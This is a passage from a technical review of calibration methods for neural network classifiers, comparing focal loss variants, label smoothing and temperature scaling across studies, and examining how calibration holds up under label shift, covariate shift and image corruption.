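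Since the focal map and temperature scaling differ when there are more than two classes, Komisarenko and Kull combined them into a two-parameter post-hoc method that applies a temperature and then the focal map, with its own γ. It works on networks trained with any loss. They fitted both parameters by minimising validation ECE. For networks trained with cross-entropy, the method reduced ECE from 3.01% with temperature scaling alone to 2.13% on CIFAR-100, and from 5.57% to 3.66% on Tiny-ImageNet. The NLL hardly changed. For focal networks that were already well calibrated, the gain was small, for example from 1.28% to 1.23% on CIFAR-100 at γ = 3.

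### The curvature explanation

Kimura and Naganuma (2024), in *Geometric Insights into Focal Loss*, argue that focal loss leads training to flatter regions of the loss surface, where small changes to the weights change the loss only slightly, and that this flatness improves calibration. They measure curvature with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights.

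In experiments on CIFAR-100, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian fell steadily as γ increased, for every architecture tested. ECE was lowest at γ of about 3 or 4 for most networks and about 10 for a vision transformer, and rose at higher values. Curvature was also tested separately from focal loss, by adding a penalty on the trace of the Hessian to the cross-entropy loss of a small two-layer network on CIFAR-10. A stronger penalty gave a lower ECE.

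Kimura and Naganuma call the link between curvature and calibration a conjecture, and the evidence does not yet distinguish it from the simpler explanation that focal loss just lowers confidence. In one of their derivations, the curvature shrinks because focal loss multiplies it by (1 − p)^γ, but dividing any loss by 100 also divides its curvature by 100 without changing which predictions minimise it. The experiment with the direct penalty avoids this objection, though it used only one small network. The best γ gave an intermediate curvature, but this would also be expected if focal loss simply lowered confidence until the model became underconfident.

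### Dual focal loss

Focal loss ignores how the network divides the remaining probability among the wrong classes. If the labelled class has 0.5, the loss is the same whether a single rival has 0.49 or nine rivals have about 0.056 each. Tao, Dong and Xu (2023) add the closest lower-ranked class to the discount:

dual focal loss = −(1 − p + r)^γ log p

Here r is the largest probability among the classes that the network ranks below the labelled one. At γ = 3, the example's weight is 0.97 in the first case and 0.17 in the second, while ordinary focal loss gives it 0.125 in both. The example therefore keeps a large weight in training as long as r is close to the labelled class's probability. Tao and colleagues prove that the loss still leads to the right choice of class. They also argue that it shrinks the range of outputs for which the ideal model must be underconfident.

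Dual focal loss had a lower ECE than focal loss with the per-example schedule in all ten comparisons on images and text. For a ResNet-50, it lowered the ECE from 1.55% to 0.46% on CIFAR-10 and from 4.50% to 1.08% on CIFAR-100. The best temperature for dual focal loss was 1.0 in all ten cases, on a grid with steps of 0.1, so temperature scaling left its ECE unchanged. Temperature scaling helped focal loss, which then had a lower ECE than dual focal loss in two of the ten cases.

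The rival class explains only part of the improvement. When Tao and colleagues replaced r with a constant 0.1, the ResNet-50's ECE on CIFAR-10 was 1.15%, so over a third of the gain came from weakening the discount by a fixed amount. A constant of 0.2 raised the ECE to 2.10%. They used a single random seed, so differences of a few tenths of a point may not recur in another training run.

### AdaFocal

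AdaFocal chooses γ by measuring calibration during training. Ghosh and colleagues had noticed that no single γ suits every level of confidence. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, γ = 4 gave the lowest overall calibration error, but it made the network underconfident in a middle confidence bin, where γ = 3 was better.

After each epoch, the method sorts the validation examples into 15 equal-count bins of confidence and updates a separate γ for each bin:

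new γ = old γ × exp(average confidence − accuracy)

If a bin is overconfident by 0.10, its γ grows by about 10.5% per epoch and nearly triples after ten epochs if the overconfidence stays the same. The update leaves γ unchanged once confidence matches accuracy. Each training example uses the γ of the bin that contains the probability of its labelled class. The method relies on training and validation examples with similar probabilities responding alike, which Ghosh and colleagues found to be roughly true.

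The formula can shrink γ but never make it negative, so it could not by itself help a network that is underconfident even when trained with cross-entropy. When γ falls below 0.2, the method therefore switches to the inverse focal loss, −(1 + p)^|γ| log p, which raises confidence by giving extra weight to examples that the network already classifies well. On CIFAR-10, γ stayed near 1 in the high-confidence bins and rose to about 20, the upper limit, in the low-confidence ones. On ImageNet, every bin except the highest-confidence one eventually switched to the inverse loss, and the ResNet-50 had an ECE of 1.87%, compared with 2.93% for cross-entropy.

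Before temperature scaling, AdaFocal had the lowest ECE in 14 of 15 comparisons with cross-entropy, label smoothing, focal loss and two other losses. These comparisons favour it somewhat, because only AdaFocal uses the validation labels during training. After temperature scaling, which uses those labels for every method, AdaFocal still had the lowest ECE in 12 of the 15.

Komisarenko and Kull could not reproduce these results, even after corresponding with Ghosh and colleagues. Their AdaFocal networks on CIFAR-100 had an ECE of 2.96% after temperature scaling, about the same as cross-entropy at 3.01%, whereas Ghosh and colleagues had reported 1.36% for the same architecture. Komisarenko and Kull suspect that the cause is a small difference in the training settings, such as the weight decay. Tao and colleagues found that AdaFocal and dual focal loss performed about equally well, and that a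 combination of the two had the lowest ECE in seven of eight cases. But their AdaFocal figures are identical to those in the original paper, so the comparison does not show whether other researchers can get the same results with the method.

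## Training losses compared, with and without temperature scaling

Label smoothing and focal loss both lower a network's confidence during training, but a fitted temperature can do the same afterwards in a fraction of a second. If lowering confidence were their only effect, a network trained with cross-entropy and then temperature-scaled would do just as well. The losses can therefore be compared fairly only after fitting a separate temperature to each network.

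### The 2020 comparison

Mukhoti and colleagues compared training losses with and without temperature scaling on eleven pairs of datasets and networks, nine with images and two with text. For each network, they tried temperatures up to 10 in steps of 0.1 and kept the one with the lowest ECE on validation data. This gave stronger baselines than choosing the temperature by minimising NLL. The table shows six of the pairs, with the ECE in percent before and after scaling and the fitted temperature in brackets.

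| Data and network | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing (α = 0.05) | Focal loss (γ = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 17.52 → 3.42 (2.1) | 7.81 → 4.01 (1.1) | 5.13 → 1.97 (1.1) |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-121 | 20.98 → 4.27 (2.3) | 12.89 → 7.52 (1.2) | 4.15 → 1.25 (1.1) |
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet | 3.23 → 0.92 (2.2) | 4.26 → 1.84 (0.8) | 1.69 → 0.97 (0.9) |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 15.32 → 5.48 (1.4) | 15.23 → 6.51 (0.7) | 1.87 → 1.87 (1.0) |
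| 20 Newsgroups, convolutional network | 17.92 → 2.39 (3.4) | 4.79 → 2.54 (1.1) | 8.67 → 3.51 (1.5) |
| SST (film reviews, two classes), Tree-LSTM | 7.37 → 2.62 (1.8) | 4.84 → 4.11 (1.2) | 16.05 → 1.78 (0.5) |

Label smoothing and focal loss each had a lower ECE than cross-entropy in ten of the eleven pairs before temperature scaling. After scaling, label smoothing had a higher ECE than cross-entropy in all eleven pairs. Focal loss with γ = 3 had a lower ECE than cross-entropy in eight pairs, and focal loss with the per-example schedule FLSD-53 had a lower ECE in all eleven.

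Some of these leads are tiny, such as 1.07% against 1.09% for a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10. Mukhoti and colleagues resampled the test images to get 90% confidence intervals and found most of the schedule's advantages statistically significant, especially before scaling. Resampling accounts for chance in the choice of test images but not for differences between training runs.

They also trained networks on the Brier score. Like focal loss, it has a gradient that shrinks faster than cross-entropy's as the predicted probability of the labelled class approaches 1, but unlike focal loss, it is a proper scoring rule. Without temperature scaling, the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 had an ECE of 6.52% when trained on the Brier score, compared with 17.52% for cross-entropy. After scaling, the Brier score gave a lower ECE than cross-entropy in only four of the eleven pairs.

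### Reading the fitted temperature

The fitted temperature shows whether a network was overconfident (above 1) or underconfident (below 1), but not how large its calibration error was. Trained with cross-entropy, the ResNet-50 needed a temperature of 2.5 on CIFAR-10, where its ECE was 4.35%, but only 1.4 on Tiny-ImageNet, where its ECE was 15.32%. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 95%, so its average confidence could exceed its accuracy by at most five points, however large its logits were.

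A fitted temperature near 1 means only that no other single temperature would calibrate the network much better, although Mukhoti and colleagues call such a network "innately calibrated". On CIFAR-100, a wide ResNet trained with label smoothing had a fitted temperature of 1.0, so temperature scaling left its ECE at 4.84%. For the same architecture trained with cross-entropy, temperature scaling reduced ECE from 15.33% to 2.88%. The smoothed network was probably overconfident at some confidence levels and underconfident at others.

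On Tiny-ImageNet, label smoothing changed the network from overconfident to underconfident but left the ECE almost the same, at 15.32% without smoothing and 15.23% with it. The temperature fell from 1.4, which corrects overconfidence, to 0.7, which corrects underconfidence. The smoothed targets alone cannot explain this change. The network was right 53% of the time, so fitting the targets exactly at α = 0.05 would have made it underconfident by only about 3 percentage points. Liu and colleagues measured an ECE of only 3.17% with the same dataset, network design and α, so the cause may lie elsewhere in the training set-up.

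The failure of focal loss on SST is easier to explain. By Komisarenko and Kull's formula for two classes, using focal loss at γ = 3 is equivalent to leaving out a temperature of 0.27. The cross-entropy network needed a temperature of 1.8, so the predicted temperature for the focal-loss network is 0.27 × 1.8 = 0.49. The measured temperature was 0.5, and applying it repaired nearly all of the damage.

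Mukhoti and colleagues also object to high temperatures because they lower confidence in right answers as well as wrong ones. After scaling, their focal-loss networks on CIFAR-10 were more confident than their cross-entropy networks. The average difference must be small, however, since the accuracies and remaining ECEs for the ResNet-50 imply that the average confidences of the cross-entropy and FLSD-53 networks differ by at most 2.3 points.

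### The case against preventing overconfidence

Wang, Feng and Zhang, in *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), argue that losses which prevent overconfidence make a network harder to calibrate after training. They trained a ResNet-32 on three image datasets and a small convolutional network on 20 Newsgroups, five times with each loss. For label smoothing and focal loss, they used the α or γ that gave the lowest ECE on the test data. They then applied either temperature scaling or histogram binning of the predicted class's confidence. The table gives the ECE in percent before correction, after temperature scaling and after binning, in that order.

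| Data | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 3.03 / 0.72 / 0.68 | 1.84 / 1.35 / 0.70 | 1.01 / 0.80 / 0.96 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6.43 / 0.95 / 0.74 | 2.72 / 2.54 / 0.94 | 3.00 / 1.39 / 1.65 |
| CIFAR-100 | 19.53 / 1.35 / 1.27 | 2.27 / 1.37 / 2.01 | 2.34 / 2.14 / 1.83 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 20.82 / 3.11 / 2.52 | 5.85 / 5.22 / 2.67 | 3.82 / 3.77 / 3.16 |

Cross-entropy had the highest ECE in every row before correction. After either correction it had the lowest, except with temperature scaling on 20 Newsgroups, where a third method, which penalises the size of the logits, had a lower ECE. A few of the gaps are negligible.

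Wang and colleagues suggest that the changed losses destroy information about which examples are hard. Networks usually learn easy examples first. If the loss keeps lowering confidence on those while the network is still fitting the hard ones, easy and hard examples end up with similar outputs. Temperature scaling cannot restore the lost difference because it only rescales the outputs.

This idea was tested by searching, after every epoch, for the temperature that gave the lowest ECE on the test set. That ECE is the best that any temperature could achieve at that point in training. With label smoothing, it began to rise around epoch 10 on SVHN and CIFAR-10, and after the learning rate was cut at epoch 100 on CIFAR-100. Stronger smoothing made the rise larger and earlier. Focal loss with a large γ gave a high ECE throughout but no marked rise, so the explanation fits label smoothing better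 than focal loss.

Wang and colleagues also grouped the training images by the epoch from which the network always classified them correctly, and compared the largest logit in each group. These logits covered a wide range in networks trained with cross-entropy, but a narrow one with the other losses, especially label smoothing, and there the images learned early and late overlapped. No temperature can separate overlapping groups, although the narrow range would be harmless by itself because a temperature below 1 would widen it.

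Encouraging overconfidence during training does not consistently improve calibration. Wang and colleagues tested this with the inverse focal loss, which AdaFocal later adopted for underconfident bins. Before correction, it usually gave a higher ECE than cross-entropy. After temperature scaling, it gave a lower ECE than cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but cross-entropy was best on SVHN and focal loss with γ = 1 was best on 20 Newsgroups. With binning, there was no clear trend.

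In all fifteen comparisons across the two studies, ECE after temperature scaling was lower for networks trained with cross-entropy than for those trained with label smoothing. Their results for focal loss differ, and the choice of γ may be the reason. Wang and colleagues chose γ to minimise ECE before temperature scaling, and their focal-loss networks were less accurate than their cross-entropy networks, with 60.4% against 64.6% on CIFAR-100 and 59.2% against 72.9% on 20 Newsgroups. On CIFAR-100, the focal-loss networks of Mukhoti and colleagues were about as accurate as their cross-entropy networks or slightly more accurate.

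### Refine, then calibrate

Splitting the loss into calibration and refinement error helps explain when changing the training loss can still matter. In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta and colleagues work through a case with two equally common classes whose inputs are normally distributed with the same covariance. Two numbers describe a logistic model in this case. Its expertise, a, measures how well the model's weights line up with the ideal ones, and its confidence level, c, is the standard deviation of its log-odds within a class. The error rate is Φ(−a/2), where Φ is the normal distribution function, and the refinement error also depends only on a. The model is calibrated when c = a.

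With a = 2, the error rate is 15.9%. If c = 4, the log-odds are twice as large as they should be, and a temperature of 2 removes all of the calibration error. A training loss that lowered c to 3 would lower the required temperature to 1.5, but the predictions after scaling would be the same. To improve them, the loss would have to raise a. Real networks rarely fit this model exactly.

Berta and colleagues use the same reasoning to decide when to stop training. After each epoch, they fit a temperature on validation data and record the loss after scaling, then keep the epoch where this loss is lowest. They trained two network designs ten times on each of three image datasets. When they stopped at the lowest unscaled validation loss, temperature scaling clearly lowered the test NLL. Choosing the epoch by the scaled loss lowered it further. Stopping at the highest validation accuracy gave less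 consistent results.

The procedure also helped in most cases on 65 tabular datasets with at least 10,000 examples, but results on smaller datasets were noisy. It needs no new training loss, and researchers can also use its criterion, the NLL after temperature scaling, to compare losses.

### Eleven settings and five corrections

In 2026, Horowitz and Gal compared eight training methods in eleven settings covering images, text and tabular data, with NLL as their main measure. They used validation NLL to choose each method's hyperparameters and final epoch. The table gives test NLL before and after temperature scaling for five of the settings.

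| Data and network | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 0.207 → 0.186 | 0.229 → 0.219 | 0.182 → 0.181 |
| CIFAR-100, wide ResNet | 0.879 → 0.807 | 0.839 → 0.837 | 0.768 → 0.768 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 1.470 → 1.442 | 1.482 → 1.456 | 1.496 → 1.495 |
| Covertype (tabular) | 0.252 → 0.248 | 0.277 → 0.259 | 0.365 → 0.293 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.813 → 0.731 | 0.641 → 0.636 | 0.785 → 0.707 |

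After temperature scaling, focal loss had a lower NLL than cross-entropy in five of the nine cases, which comprise five image settings, three tabular datasets and 20 Newsgroups. It was also more accurate in those five cases and less accurate in the other four. Several of the differences are within the variation between training runs, but we would expect this pattern if focal loss helps after scaling only when it improves the classifier itself.

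Smoothing does not follow this pattern. It raised accuracy in eight of the nine cases but lowered the scaled NLL in only two. With the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy from 93.7% to 94.6% but also raised the scaled NLL by 0.033. This is consistent with Xia and colleagues' finding that smoothing makes confidence less useful for identifying errors. The Brier score for that network, which Horowitz and Gal report before scaling, was better with smoothing (0.087) than with cross-entropy (0.095).

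Temperature scaling also removed most of the differences in ECE between methods. In the four CIFAR settings, the gap between the best and worst of the eight methods was 2.2 to 6.3 percentage points before scaling and 0.5 to 1.1 after. With the ResNet-50, cross-entropy had a lower ECE after scaling than label smoothing and focal loss on all three image datasets. On the tabular datasets, focal loss still had a much higher ECE, for example 5.58% against 0.93% on Jannis.

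The changed losses gained so little partly because Horowitz and Gal kept the model from the epoch with the lowest validation NLL, before severe overconfidence could develop. Their cross-entropy ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 had an uncorrected ECE of 5.9%, compared with 17.5% in the study by Mukhoti and colleagues.

Horowitz and Gal's own method, NeSCal, adds a penalty to cross-entropy when the network makes different predictions for examples with similar internal features. After temperature scaling, it had the lowest NLL in seven of the eight image and tabular settings. Horowitz and Gal also applied four other corrections to every network: Dirichlet calibration, which is a more flexible map for many classes, and three methods that use where an input lies among the network's internal features. When each training method was paired with the best of its five corrections, NeSCal still led in six of the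 eight settings.

The penalty's advantage can survive temperature scaling because the penalty reduces errors that differ between similar images, while temperature scaling reduces errors that they share. Suppose two similar images each have an 80% chance of being classified correctly, but the network's confidences are 0.95 and 0.75. Averaging them to 0.85 reduces the sum of the squared errors from 0.025 to 0.005, and no single temperature could bring both confidences to 0.80. If both confidences were 0.95, averaging would change nothing, but a temperature could correct them.

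NeSCal is not always the better choice. On 20 Newsgroups it barely improved on cross-entropy after scaling (0.729 against 0.731). Label smoothing reached 0.636 because it raised accuracy from 76.9% to 83.2%.

### The optimiser matters too

The benefit of changing the loss also depends on the optimiser, the rule that updates the network's weights. Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with four optimisers and applied no post-hoc correction. SGD follows the gradient directly, AdamW adapts the step size for each weight, and Muon evens out the update's size across directions. SAM searches for weights where the loss stays low if the weights change slightly. The table gives the ECE in percent.

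| Optimiser | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 8.1 | 8.2 | 2.9 |
| AdamW | 6.1 | 5.9 | 4.2 |
| Muon | 6.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| SAM | 2.0 | 6.7 | 8.9 |

Focal loss had the lowest ECE with the first three optimisers, though its results varied by nearly two points between runs. Smoothing clearly helped only with Muon. With SAM, smoothing more than tripled the ECE and focal loss more than quadrupled it. SAM tends to reduce overconfidence by itself, so adding smoothing or focal loss probably made the network underconfident. A temperature below 1 might have reversed much of the increase in ECE.

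Morosini and colleagues trained for only 10,000 steps in every run and reached 75% to 86% accuracy, compared with about 95% for the CIFAR-10 networks of Mukhoti and colleagues, so the exact figures may not carry over to fully trained networks.

### Choosing a method

A practitioner with a calibration set has little reason to use label smoothing for calibration. A good default is to train with cross-entropy, choose the epoch by the validation loss after temperature scaling, and then fit the final temperature. Focal loss is worth trying as an alternative, and is better judged by its NLL after scaling than by its ECE before scaling. The calibration set does not need to be large. Wang and colleagues varied its size from 1,000 to 5,000 images, and temperature scaling gave a low ECE with only 1,000.

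If a model passes uncertain cases to a person, it also matters how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues found in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* that most calibration methods either don't improve this separation or make it worse.

Without a calibration set, changing the loss may be the only protection against overconfidence, but it is hard to know how much to change it. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, the best α ranged from 0.01 to 0.09 and the best γ from 1 to 5 across four datasets, and on CIFAR-10 the best strength fell as they added training data. Choosing α or γ reliably requires labelled examples held out from training, and anyone who has those can fit a temperature instead.

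If no examples can be spared, training accuracy is a rough guide to which loss to use. A network that classifies nearly all its training examples correctly after many epochs is probably overconfident. FLSD-53 is then a reasonable choice, since it lowered the uncorrected ECE in ten of the eleven pairs that Mukhoti and colleagues tested. Plain cross-entropy is safer if training accuracy stays well below 100%, as it often does on ImageNet, or if the optimiser is SAM.

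## Use on data from a different distribution

Most of the comparisons so far tested a method on data much like the data used to fit it. After deployment, the data often change. For example, a hospital may buy a new scanner, or a disease may become rarer. Researchers call this a distribution shift. None of the four methods adjusts to one by itself, because each relies on values fitted to the original data.

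A temperature reflects the average gap between confidence and accuracy on the calibration set. In the earlier example with logits (8, 4, 2) and an accuracy of 80%, the fitted temperature gave a confidence of 0.825. Suppose the network gives the same logits to a batch of blurred images, but class 1 is correct in 60% of cases and class 2 in the rest. The confidence stays at 0.825. A temperature of about 3.6 would suit the new images, but finding it requires labels for them.

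Histogram binning sets each bin's value to the fraction of positives among its calibration examples. A bin with 36 positives among 50 examples therefore assigns a probability of 0.72 to every later case that falls in it, whether or not such cases are still positive 72% of the time.

With label smoothing and focal loss, the amount of softening is fixed during training. The α or γ that offsets overfitting on one dataset has no relation to how far accuracy will fall on another. Joy and colleagues found this problem with the Brier score, another loss that lowers confidence. On ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, a wide ResNet trained on the Brier score had an ECE of 0.92%, against 2.15% for cross-entropy. On artificially corrupted versions of the images, its ECE was 16.21%, slightly higher than the 15.70% for cross-entropy.

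### A change in the base rate

There is an exact correction for label shift, in which the share of each class changes but the inputs within each class look the same as before. For example, a disease may become rarer while its symptoms stay the same.

Suppose a calibration set has 500 positive and 500 negative cases, and one bin holds 36 of the positives and 14 of the negatives. Histogram binning stores 36/50 = 0.72 for this bin, which receives 7.2% of all positives and 2.8% of all negatives. At the same rates, the bin will receive about 7.2 positives and 25.2 negatives from a new population of 100 positives and 900 negatives. The frequency of positives in the bin is then 7.2/32.4 ≈ 0.22, less than a third of the stored value.

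*Shift Happens* (2021) gives the general formula, which follows from Bayes' theorem and works for any number of classes:

new pₖ = pₖwₖ / Σⱼ pⱼwⱼ

Here wₖ is the new share of class k divided by its old share. In the example, w is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for positives and 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for negatives, which again turns 0.72 into 0.22.

The formula also applies to temperature-scaled probabilities, where it is equivalent to adding log wₖ to each scaled logit. Changing the temperature cannot make the same correction. With two classes, a probability of 0.72 stays above 0.5 at every temperature, but the correct value is now below 0.5, so the correction changes the predicted class.

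The correction relies on two conditions. First, the scores within each class must keep the same distribution, which is explicit in the derivation in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025). A new screening programme that finds milder cases would break this condition, because milder cases probably get lower scores.

Second, the original probabilities must be calibrated. If the network outputs 0.95 for cases that are positive 72% of the time, the formula gives 0.68 instead of 0.22. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) tested the correction on simulated data with a simple classifier calibrated by binning. After the shift, the probabilities were clearly off without the correction and almost perfectly calibrated with it.

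### Estimating the new base rate

A user who doesn't know the new class shares can often estimate them from unlabelled cases, but simply counting the classifier's predictions gives a biased estimate. For example, a classifier that detects 80% of positives and wrongly flags 10% of negatives will flag 17% of a population in which 10% are positive.

*On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (Moreo, 2025) describes the simplest way to correct the estimated share of positives under label shift. The classifier's true and false positive rates stay the same under label shift, so the user can measure them on the original data. If they are 0.80 and 0.10, and the classifier labels 17% of the new data positive, the corrected estimate is (0.17 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.10, or 10%.

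A method that Saerens and colleagues published in 2002 uses the probabilities instead of the predicted classes. It starts from the old class shares and repeats two steps until the shares stop changing:

1. Correct every new case's probabilities with the formula above, using the current estimate of the shares.
2. Average the corrected probabilities to get a new estimate of the shares.

Maximum likelihood adaptation to label shift requires no retraining, but it needs calibrated probabilities. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2019) found that it was a very strong baseline if the network was calibrated first. Its main rivals at the time worked with uncalibrated outputs but required retraining the network. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) proposes an estimator that depends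 on a weaker form of calibration.

### A change in the inputs

Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, but the probability of each class given the input does not. A classifier that output the true probability for every input would stay calibrated. Real classifiers give similar scores to inputs with different true probabilities, so the correct probability for a given score depends on which inputs receive it.

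In an earlier example, the bin with value 0.72 contained two groups of equal size, one positive 64% of the time and the other 80%. If the first group grows to 90% of the bin, the correct value falls to 0.656. The overall class shares are not enough to determine the new value, so no formula like the one for label shift applies.

Importance weighting can help if the user knows how the mix of groups has changed. It weights each calibration example by its group's frequency in the new data divided by that group's frequency in the old data. Here the weights are 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for the first group and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for the second, and the weighted frequency in the calibration set is 0.656.

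According to *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), this weighting works only if the class probabilities given the input are unchanged and the old data covers every kind of input found in the new data. Corrupted images violate the second condition, because weighting sharp photographs differently can't show how often a network misclassifies blurred ones.

### How calibration fails as corruption increases

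Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran the first large comparison of calibration under shift. They fitted a temperature on clean validation data and then tested networks on images with 16 types of corruption, such as blur and noise, each at five intensities. They also tested a model that predicts clicks on online advertisements, simulating shift by replacing a growing share of the categorical features with random values.

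The paper compares temperature scaling with two methods that average several predictions. An ensemble averages the predictions of ten networks trained from different random starting points. The other method keeps dropout on at test time and averages the predictions from repeated runs. Each group of three numbers in the table gives the lower quartile, median and upper quartile of the ECE, in percent, over the shifted versions of the data.

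| Data | No correction | Temperature scaling | Dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.7 / 12.7 / 28.8 | 2.2 / 4.9 / 18.0 | 2.1 / 3.4 / 17.4 | 3.1 / 3.7 / 11.0 |
| ImageNet | 5.7 / 10.2 / 16.4 | 3.1 / 7.2 / 12.9 | 1.7 / 4.3 / 10.9 | 2.2 / 3.2 / 5.3 |
| Ad clicks | 4.1 / 9.7 / 13.5 | 5.5 / 11.3 / 14.9 | 4.3 / 8.5 / 11.6 | 4.4 / 10.0 / 14.1 |

On images, a temperature fitted on clean data was still better than no correction, but the ensemble's advantage over it grew as the corruption increased. At the upper quartile on ImageNet, the temperature-scaled model's ECE was more than twice the ensemble's.

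Ensembles have an advantage here because their confidence can fall on inputs where the networks disagree. For example, two networks might both give a sharp photograph a 0.95 probability of being a cat, but if blur makes one of them give "dog" 0.95 instead, the average probability of "cat" drops to about 0.5. Ovadia and colleagues tested whether the gain came simply from using more parameters, but single networks with twice as many filters did no better under medium or strong corruption. Five networks were enough for most of the benefit.

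On the advertising data, temperature scaling did worse than no correction at each of the three quartiles, and it also had a worse Brier score. One possible reason is that the model was slightly underconfident on clean data. The fitted temperature would then have been below 1, which would have raised the model's confidence on the shifted data, where its predictions were less accurate.

These experiments used older network designs than the vision transformers that Minderer and colleagues found to be better calibrated, so the errors may differ in size on newer designs. The same failure appears in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tested models pretrained on satellite images. For one of them, under moderately heavy artificial cloud, a temperature fitted on clear images changed the ECE from 0.400 to 0.403. Scaling still lowered the NLL at every level of cloud, even where it raised the ECE.

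Joy and colleagues found that using a separate temperature for each input, which could in principle adapt to unfamiliar images, helped little. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, a wide ResNet's ECE was 12.28% with a single temperature and 12.17% with their method. The gain was larger for a ResNet-50 on corrupted CIFAR-10, where ECE fell from 12.72% to 10.86%, but this was still many times its 1.13% on clean images. The model that predicts the temperatures was trained only on clean data.

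### Temperature scaling and label smoothing on text

Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, compared temperature scaling with label smoothing on two pretrained language models, BERT and RoBERTa. They trained each model on one dataset and tested it on that dataset and on a harder one for the same task:

- **Inference:** deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They trained on SNLI and also tested on MNLI, which covers more genres.
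- **Paraphrase:** deciding whether two sentences mean the same. They trained on questions from the website Quora (QQP) and also tested on tweets (TwitterPPDB).
- **Common sense:** choosing the most plausible of four continuations. They trained on SWAG and also tested on HellaSWAG, which its creators designed to mislead pretrained models.

The temperature was always fitted on the training domain, and the label smoothing factor was 0.1. The table gives the ECE in percent, averaged over five training runs. Each group compares hard targets, hard targets with temperature scaling, and label smoothing without scaling.

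| Test data | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (same domain) | 2.54 / 1.14 / 7.12 | 1.93 / 0.84 / 6.38 |
| MNLI (new domain) | 7.03 / 3.61 / 3.74 | 3.62 / 1.46 / 4.50 |
| QQP (same domain) | 2.71 / 0.97 / 6.33 | 2.33 / 0.88 / 6.11 |
| TwitterPPDB (new domain) | 8.51 / 7.15 / 6.30 | 9.55 / 7.86 / 8.91 |
| SWAG (same domain) | 2.49 / 0.85 / 10.01 | 1.76 / 0.76 / 8.81 |
| HellaSWAG (new domain) | 12.62 / 12.83 / 5.73 | 11.93 / 11.22 / 2.14 |

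Temperature scaling was much better than label smoothing whenever the domain stayed the same. In new domains, temperature scaling was better on MNLI, label smoothing was clearly better on HellaSWAG, and each was better for one of the two models on TwitterPPDB.

Smoothing probably did well on HellaSWAG because the underconfidence it causes offset the model's overconfidence there. On SWAG, smoothing seems to have made RoBERTa underconfident by about nine points. On HellaSWAG, where accuracy fell from 82% to 42%, the model trained on hard targets was overconfident by about twelve. The same smoothing was too strong for RoBERTa on MNLI, where accuracy fell only to 79%. Choosing α = 0.1 to prepare for an unknown shift would therefore worsen calibration on familiar data and might not improve it on other data.

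The correction a model needs can differ considerably between datasets. The best temperature for BERT was 0.99 on SWAG and 3.61 on HellaSWAG, but the values for SNLI and MNLI were closer, at 1.20 and 1.41.

Desai and Durrett also applied temperature scaling to the smoothed models, and ECE rose in all six same-domain cases. This is surprising, since a temperature below 1 should have reduced the models' underconfidence. The fitting procedure may have been at fault, so these results are weak evidence on whether the two methods can work together.

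### Training losses and corrections on real-world shifts

Artificial corruption may not resemble the changes in data that occur when classifiers are used. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) tested eight image tasks with natural shifts, such as different hospital scanners or stains, new wildlife camera locations, and a change from photographs to other kinds of image. They trained 420 models and combined five training losses with several post-hoc methods. They fixed the smoothing factor at 0.05 for all tasks because a practitioner could not tune it on data that had not yet arrived.

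Without post-hoc correction, the best training method combined label smoothing with entropy regularisation, a penalty on predictions that are too concentrated. For networks trained from scratch, this combination had the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks. On two of them, its ECE was half that of cross-entropy. Smoothing and the entropy penalty were each less consistent alone, and focal loss did not match the combination.

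After post-hoc correction, no training loss consistently beat cross-entropy, much as on unshifted data.

The most effective change for a single network was to add unrelated images to the calibration set. Roschewitz and colleagues added about one photograph of a texture for every ten ordinary calibration images. This improved calibration on shifted data in all eight tasks, even for mammograms and tissue slides, which look nothing like the textures. Temperature scaling with the added images did at least as well as a more complex method designed for shifted data.

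A plausible explanation is that the network cannot classify the textures correctly, so its confidence on them pushes the fitted temperature up. The higher temperature then suits shifted data better but unshifted data worse. On several tasks, the added images raised the error on unshifted test data, sometimes substantially.

For ensembles, scaling each network separately on ordinary calibration data and then averaging gave the best results under shift, while using the texture images often made calibration worse. Models that started from large pretrained networks were better calibrated under shift than models trained from scratch, whichever correction was used.

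Histogram binning has hardly been tested on shifted inputs. Roschewitz and colleagues and Ovadia and colleagues both left it out. Isotonic regression is the method in the 2025 study most similar to histogram binning. The post-hoc methods in that study did not differ significantly from one another once the researchers accounted for the added texture images. This result gives no reason to expect binning to be unusually robust or fragile, but the evidence is indirect.

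### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

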